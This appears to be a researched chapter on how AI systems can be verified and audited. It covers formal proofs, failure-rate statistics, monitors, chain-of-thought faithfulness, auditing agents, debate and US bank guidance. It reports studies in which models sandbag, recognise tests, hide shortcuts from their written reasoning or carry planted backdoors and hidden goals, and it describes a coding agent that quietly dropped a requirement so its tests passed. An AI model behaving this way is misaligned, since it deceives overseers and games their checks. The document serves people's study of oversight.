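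Good results count in an AI system's favour, but it needs a longer and more varied record than a person to earn the same trust. Human psychology is familiar enough that a manager can guess from an underwriter's first hundred decisions how the next hundred will go. A neural network that has valued a hundred houses sensibly might still misjudge the next one because of an odd phrase in the description. Underwriters also have a reason to be careful, because they can lose their job or licence. That threat has no effect on software, although the bank using it remains liable. Finally, copies of one model all fail on the same cases, whereas underwriters have different blind spots.

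The comparison with medicine is weakest where the task keeps changing. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Research with AI Agents* that a laboratory can validate a blood analyser once against reference samples and then rely on it, because the analyser's task is fixed and the samples represent it. An AI agent gets a different task each time. They suggest validating the fixed tools that an agent uses, such as an image analyser, but this leaves the agent's choice of tools and inputs unvalidated. They expect agents to be most useful where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance.

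### How a machine-checked proof works

The strictest criterion is a specification written in mathematical language. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or argument meets such a specification. Suppose a bank wants to be certain that its lending program never lends anyone more than five times their annual income:

1. Someone writes the requirement as a formula: for every application, if the program approves it, then loan ≤ 5 × income.
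2. Someone describes the program in the same formal language. This one approves an application if the score is at least 205 and the loan is at most 5 × income.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof. Take any application that the program approves. Both conditions must hold for it, so the second one does, and that is the requirement.
4. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not.
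5. A person confirms that the formula expresses what the bank meant and that the description matches the program the bank runs.

These few lines cover every possible applicant, which even a million test applications could not do. Lean and Rocq are among the best-known proof checkers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013.

Because of the fourth step, nobody has to trust or understand the author of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Unlike the model, the checker's core is a small program that people can study closely. It can still fail, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs.

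No program can do all of the fifth step, because part of it is a comparison with what people intended. A lending program that refuses everybody also satisfies the formula above. If the "income" field holds monthly income for some applicants and annual income for others, the proof is still valid, but the bank has not enforced the limit it wanted.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas because the proof is the entire result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

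Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. A proof checker catches mistakes such as a wrong sign, provided someone has formalised the argument that contains them.

Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, the code may not prove what the manuscript claims. According to Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, 290 OpenAI theorems have such code, but in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code never states the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture itself, but a reader who heard that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does.

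A formal statement can also contain errors that are easy to overlook. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be discovered, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that weakens the statement is more dangerous. For example, if a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, every claim about those objects is true and the proof succeeds.

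Reading a theorem's formal statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest results in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports having met no one who claims to have checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

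Checkers can sometimes compare a new statement with one that people already trust. When a team of AI agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. This works only if a trusted version exists, and no standard library contains a bank's lending rules.

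### 123 software libraries

Software is harder to verify than mathematics because the proof has to describe a machine as well as an argument. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, with help from the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

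The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes, but cover only the inputs they try. Anthropic turned each test into a claim that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The number of possible inputs of that size has over 150 million digits, so testing could not have established the same thing. Claude wrote proofs of these claims, and Rocq checked them.

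The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a real improvement over proofs about the code programmers write, because it removes the need to trust the compiler that translates one into the other. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that during this work Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that the proofs total about 180 million lines. No person will read these proofs, or needs to, since a typical program had 18,000 instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

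People do need to read the conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, running on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled Linux operating system. Each program runs one sequence of instructions at a time. OpenNET lists simultaneous threads, code that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover. If a bank uses one of these libraries inside a large, multithreaded program on a different processor, the proofs are useful evidence about the library's code, but the theorem doesn't cover the bank's use of it.

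A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. A library that reads invoices could drop a zero from every total and still finish normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such "logic bugs" as violations of the implicit rules about how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can exclude a logic bug only if someone has stated the rule that the bug would break.

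An independent test of a verified program gives a good idea of how far a proof can be trusted. AI agents had written lean-zip, a data compression program, and proved that any file under a gigabyte is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed all signs of the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the program over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two other bugs, one in the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. When a crafted file triggered a request for an enormous amount of memory, a sum overflowed and the runtime set aside only about 23 bytes.

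This is an impressive result for the verified code, but the theorem alone does not show that the compressor saves any space. It would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged.

### Proving the wrong thing

The most worrying errors are in the specification, because a proof then certifies the mistake. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) criticised a formal specification by the company Cryspen for ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging encryption keys. According to the critique, the specification had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. The proof that the program matched the specification was also missing, and Cryspen's files set the checker to assume that step. Completing the proof would only have shown that the program matched the wrong function.

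Symbolic Software is a critic, and a specification error does not imply that the program computed the wrong thing. But Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the company was revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. If specialists can leave such an error in a short public standard for 18 months, a bank should expect errors in its own specifications.

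AI systems make the problem worse by meeting requirements as written but not as intended. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if someone had thought to specify that the database must keep its data.

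Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They sell verification services, so this conclusion suits them, but a project on the Signal messaging app supports it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the app. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. People therefore have to check only about 0.4% as much text, but at 100 lines an hour, one expert would still need about 260 hours to read it.

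Researchers can also test a specification. In the October project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the team checked the description by running over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the ordinary Python interpreter. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

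### Which sectors can say exactly what they want?

The value of formal verification to a sector depends on whether anyone can write down its requirements. Most jobs contain some requirements that are exact and others that are not:

| Sector | Easy to state exactly | Hard to state exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Decompressing a file returns the original | The program is pleasant to use |
| Finance | No order exceeds $1 million | The trading strategy is prudent |
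| Physical operations | The robot slows down when its sensor reports an object within a metre | The robot never injures anyone |
| Law | The filing date is before the deadline | The advice serves the client's interests |

Software has the most exact requirements, especially in components that other programs use, such as compression, encryption and databases. Keles compares these components to a car's engine, and the user interface to the car's seat, which has no formula. In the hypothetical warehouse failure, the rule "Never mark an item as expired before its expiry date" would have been easy to formalise, and the checker would then have rejected the agent's tidying of the code. But somebody would still have to decide which time zone applies and whether 03/04 means March or April.

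Trading limits are nearly as exact, and a firm can put them in a small program that checks an opaque model's orders before they reach the market. The program blocks any order that breaks a limit, so a proof that it enforces the limits holds whatever the model does. But trades that stay within the limits can still be unsafe. In the flash crash of May 2010, the large seller's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, and selling this way made the crash worse. A proof that the algorithm followed this rule correctly would not have shown that the rule was safe.

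A proof that a robot is safe depends on physical assumptions. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres a second, takes a tenth of a second to react and slows by 4 metres a second every second (invented figures). It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking, so it can provably stop within a metre. If oil on the floor halves its braking, it needs 1.2 metres. The proof is still correct, but only for a dry floor. Sensing is another weak point, because robots often use a neural network to recognise people, and nobody has an exact definition of what a person looks like to a camera.

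Legal advice is the hardest to specify. Laws use words such as "reasonable" so that judges can apply them to cases that lawmakers did not foresee, and a formula would remove that freedom. Software can check that a cited case exists more easily than it can check that the case supports the argument. Lotz and Wenzel cite research on AI models with web search, which found that a quarter to a half of the models' citations pointed to a real, relevant source that did not support the specific claim. Those were not legal citations, but a lawyer who checks only whether a case exists would miss the same fault.

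### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Where no exact specification exists, an organisation can still count failures. The formula for comprehension audits applies here too: a system that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without failing. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

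(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

A rate that sounds tiny may still mean many failures for a system that acts ten million times a day:

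| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Possible failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 error-free trials cannot establish that. Such a system could complete 30 million trials in three days, so running them may be easy, but judging them is harder because someone has to know the right answer for each. That answer can take weeks to emerge for a fraudulent card payment and years for a loan that ends in default.

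Measuring the rate of severe accidents takes an even longer record. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death. Strictly speaking, it would have to restart the count whenever it changed the software in a way that could affect safety.

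The trials must also be independent. If a bank's 3,000 test applications are variations on 30 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the limit on the failure rate is one in ten.

### Rare cases, new conditions and models that recognise tests

Failures usually cluster in particular kinds of case. Suppose a loan agent mishandles every applicant who has recently changed their name, and one applicant in 10,000 has done so (an invented figure). The chance that 3,000 random tests include no such applicants is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. At ten million applications a day, the agent would get 1,000 of them wrong. Testers can look for such groups deliberately, but only if they suspect that the group matters.

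The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble the trials. A lending model's perfect record during an economic boom is little evidence of how it will perform in a recession, and a bank that has only a count of past successes cannot tell which changes will make the model fail.

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to do this, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

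The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether auditors can detect deliberate underperformance. In its *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse in certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Tests from the outside failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. Because the institute's researchers built in the underperformance, the study shows that such behaviour is hard to detect but does not show that it is common.

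In an alignment case study published in 2026, the institute tested whether ordinary models would sabotage safety research. It gave four leading models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. However, the researchers asked two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, to distinguish tests from real use, and both could. A model that can tell the difference may not act on it, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, this ability makes the test results weaker evidence about real use, because 3,000 clean trials in recognisable tests put a limit only on how often a model fails when it can tell that someone is testing it.

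An organisation can avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests by checking real work instead. If a bank has experts check 3,000 of last month's decisions, chosen at random, the model could not have treated those decisions differently, because they were chosen after it made them. If the experts find no errors, the failure rate that month was probably low. But the bank learns of any errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and a sample of 3,000 will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions.

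## Can AI systems audit other AI systems?

A bank's experts can check only a sample of its AI system's decisions, but an AI auditor could read every one and report a problem the same day. Anthropic built auditing agents partly because it expects to have more models to audit, and more to check in each one, than people can manage unassisted. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic already uses Claude models to monitor AI agents on its own systems and to help assess new models. But an AI auditor is itself an opaque model, so its verdicts also need supporting evidence.

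### Reading another system's work

A monitor is a model that reads another system's actions, and often its chain of thought, and flags anything suspicious. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game called Backdoor Code. One model, the attacker, added a backdoor to a program that solved a difficult programming problem. The backdoor was a hidden flaw that produced a wrong result on an input the attacker chose, and the program still had to pass its ordinary tests. The researchers then removed the comments from the code and asked another model, the guard, to look for hidden behaviour.

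More capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no more likely to fool the guard. The task was easier than real auditing because each backdoor was in a single program and was often obvious to a person.

Engels and colleagues compared this game with three others by giving each model ratings like those of chess players. If the attacker's rating is D points above the guard's, then

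Probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At D = 400, the guard wins one game in 11. The researchers also fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable overall:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
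|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than chance. All four figures are projections from fitted lines, and the one for Backdoor Code looks too pessimistic, because even the strongest attackers in the actual games succeeded little more than 50% of the time against the weakest guards. The general pattern that oversight usually gets harder as the capability gap widens is more believable than the exact percentages.

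A monitor can also overwhelm people with false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical bank makes ten million decisions a day, one in 10,000 of them faulty, and its monitor catches 90% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions. Each day the monitor would catch 900 of the 1,000 faults and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and the bank would again need people to read them all.

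### Is a chain of thought good evidence?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought may discover a plan before the model carries it out, but only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does by asking models multiple-choice questions, then repeating them with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model switched to C, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

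The models often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Averaged across six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), training that rewarded correct answers made the models' reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. These models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

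A model may be less likely to acknowledge a hint in its written reasoning when the hint is useful. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This could be a problem for auditors, because a lending model that relies on postcodes might omit them from its written reasoning when they help it predict defaults.

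*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that models often reveal cheating in their chain of thought when the cheating takes several steps and a lot of exploration, but frequently cheat without mentioning it when the task is more direct. One likely reason is that a model needs to write out its working to follow a long plan, but not to copy a hinted answer. An admission of cheating is therefore strong evidence and deserves investigation, but the absence of one proves little, especially on easy tasks.

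### Training away the evidence

Chains of thought become even less reliable if developers train on them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident at Google. A penalty meant to stop a model from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, had also applied to the model's written reasoning.

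Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Over its course:

- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning
- signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent
- the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

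Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning them. If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention 46. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. One small run can't establish how large the effect would be in other models, but its direction is consistent with an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes how they used a second model to monitor an agent's reasoning.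 Under too much training pressure, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can push it to stop cheating or to stop writing about cheating, and the second may be easier to learn. Similarly, bank clerks who are fined for every mistake they enter in a logbook may stop recording their mistakes. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

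An auditor who wants to use a model's chain of thought as evidence should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or punished what the model wrote there, since this is recorded in the developer's records and not in the model's output. The auditor should also ask how the developer chose which model to release. If a company trains 20 versions and keeps the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, it may select a model that leaves problems out of its reasoning, even if training never penalized the model for mentioning them.

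### Agents that probe a model

An auditing agent can try to provoke a system into misbehaving instead of waiting for it to happen. Anthropic tested three such agents on models in which its researchers had planted bad behaviours, so the researchers knew what there was to find.

One agent receives a description of a behaviour, such as flattering users, and writes a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Another agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without looking for anything in particular. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. The agent also picked up a planted habit from one of the models it was testing, a habit that grew stronger as a conversation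 went on.

The third agent, the investigator, found a model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would produce at least one correct answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), but a person or another system would still have to identify which answer was correct.

Sheshadri and colleagues found the same difficulty in AuditBench, their set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Their agent sometimes saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. It also tended to use a helpful tool only five to ten times, too few to explore a model's behaviour systematically, before going back to ordinary conversation.

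The right tool can help a great deal in a particular case. One model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, so ordinary questions revealed nothing. One tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and some of these began by claiming to come from an Anthropic researcher. When the auditing agent sent such messages back, the model became effusive. With a different model, which subtly argued against AI regulation, the agent's success rate rose from 0% to 88% when it could use an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But an auditor does not know in advance which tool will work. Behaviours that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by themselves.

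### Debate before a weaker judge

Monitors and probing agents have to find faults themselves. In debate, two models argue against each other and the auditor only has to decide which has the better argument, so it can be less capable than they are. The hope is that a flaw is easier to recognise once an equally capable opponent has pointed it out.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions with only the proposer's argument, a setup called consultancy. The score in the last column gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising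 incorrect ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's solo success | Judge's solo success | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
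| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

Debate clearly helped three pairs and had no measurable effect on the other two. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In the three pairs it helped, the judge's rate of approving incorrect solutions, the error an auditor most wants to avoid, fell by seven to ten percentage points.

The gap between debater and judge doesn't explain the difference by itself, since it was almost the same in the first two rows. Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. This explanation fits the data, but five pairs are too few to confirm it.

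Letting the debaters reply to each other added nothing, so a single independent critique was as useful as a full debate and took less computation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that when models learned from the judge's verdicts, extra turns did help if the judge was weak, but not if it was stronger.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each wrote three short arguments. Non-expert human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one side, the judges' accuracy did not improve.

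A gain of 16 points is substantial, but these judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, on questions where guessing would be right half the time. Their accuracy started low partly because the researchers wanted about half of them to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges had less room to improve. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

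Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of similar models, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with a wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

### Two auditors with the same blind spot

An organisation can ask a second AI system to check what the first has passed. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. If each monitor misses a share p of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

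Share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is what they would both miss by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. For two monitors that each miss 10%, p² is 1% and p(1 − p) is 9%:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Faults missed by the first that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
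| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 550 of every 10,000 faults get past both, compared with 100 if the misses were independent. A second monitor that misses 20% of faults can therefore be a better choice if its misses are independent of the first's, because only 200 would then get past both.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similar models' mistakes are. They started from a measure called error consistency:

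k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent monitors that each catch 90% of faults would agree on 82% of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For equally accurate monitors, k equals the correlation in the table. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it accounts for each model's confidence and no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

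They applied it to 130 openly available models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This agrees with what Ross and colleagues found for trading decisions. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models well behind the current frontier, so it does not give a value of ρ for two monitors reading loan files.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, similar models still received higher marks after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The study does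 not prove that similarity causes the favouritism, but shared errors would produce this result, since a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark its wrong answer as correct. A bank should therefore be wary of using another copy of the same model to audit its loan agent.

### Who checks the auditor?

If a model needs an auditor, an AI auditor presumably does too. Engels and colleagues analyse a chain in which a trusted model audits a slightly more capable one, which then audits an even more capable one. Every audit must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

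Whether the chain helps depends on who has the advantage when auditor and system are equally capable. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to both sides, and that the auditor would lead an equally capable system by 800 points at the auditing task (an invented figure). Against a system 800 points more capable, the auditor has no lead, and a single audit succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the auditor leads by 400 points at each step, so each audit succeeds 91% of the time and both succeed 83% of the time. If the auditor has no lead over an equally capable system, the chain lowers the chance of success. Against a system 400 points more capable, one direct audit succeeds 9% of the time, while two smaller steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

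This calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues caution that errors might compound in practice. People also still have to establish that the first auditor deserves trust.

People can't repeat all of an AI auditor's work, but they can check parts of it. In Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage test, the auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the human auditor read the highest-scoring ones and found the evidence missing from the agent's summary. If 1% of the transcripts had contained sabotage (an invented figure), a random sample of 50 would have had only a 39% chance of including an example.

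Reading only the cases an AI auditor scores highest works only if its scores are accurate, so people also need to check a random sample of the cases it passed. Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 decisions, flags 200, of which 100 are actually faulty, and passes the other 9,800. Experts check 300 of the passed decisions and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed decisions are faulty, but that could still mean up to 98 missed faults. The auditor may have caught nearly all the faults or only about half of them. To show that it caught at least 90%, the experts would need to check roughly 2,600 passed decisions without finding a fault. They should also judge each case before seeing the AI's verdict, since people tend to accept automated recommendations and would otherwise miss the same faults.

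A cheaper way to test an AI auditor is to plant known faults among the decisions it reviews. If experts plant 100 faults and the auditor catches 90, its true rate of catching faults of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The experts can repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. But they can plant only the faults they can think of, and real ones may be harder to spot.

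## What do audit rules and outside inspectors cover today?

A bank can test its AI auditor by planting faults, but whether it has to test the auditor, or even the loan agent, depends on the country and on how regulators classify the system. Organisations that use AI are mostly subject to rules about particular activities, such as lending or filing court documents, while developers of the most capable models are subject to newer rules about how they manage severe risks. A bank that builds its agent on another company's model depends on both sets of rules.

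### How American banks check models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of harm from relying on a wrong or misused model. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people who understood a model but had not built it should look for its weaknesses and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

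These people, called validators, judged whether a model was conceptually sound, meaning that good evidence supported its design and assumptions. They kept checking that it still worked as customers and markets changed, and they compared its forecasts with what happened. Take the bank that expected 400 defaults among 10,000 loans and saw 410. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, so ten extra defaults mean little. At 460 defaults, three standard deviations above the forecast, the validators would want an explanation. (Borrowers tend to get into trouble together in a recession, so larger swings are then normal.)

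Comparing forecasts with outcomes works as well for a neural network as for a scorecard, but judging a neural network's conceptual soundness is much harder. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a lender whose machine-learning model combined hundreds of features in ways its staff could not understand. The lender's compliance experts removed features that were correlated with characteristics it was not allowed to use. Because the lender did not know why the model worked, it sought stronger evidence that it did, by setting a higher performance standard and planning to run the old model alongside it.

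### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies called generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". They advise that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything left out, as quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*.

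Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the new guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It applies when a bank refuses a loan using a statistical scorecard or a neural network that estimates the chance of default, but not when the bank uses a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone with three missed payments, or an AI agent built on a language model. The guidance therefore omits both the easiest decisions to check and the hardest. US lending law still entitles the applicant to accurate reasons for the refusal, whichever system made the decision.

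The agencies had a reasonable case for leaving agents out. Traditional methods compare a number with an outcome, while an agent produces a series of actions that may have no single right answer. The Financial Stability Board calls assessing agents' performance a live area of research. Applying a checklist from 2011 to agents might have produced reports that sounded certain but meant little. But effective challenge does not depend on any particular technology, so the agencies could have asked banks to apply it to agents while better tests were developed.

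The guidance has little force even where it applies. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Examiners can still act against unsafe banking under their other powers.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* explains that such a request gathers views without imposing rules. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

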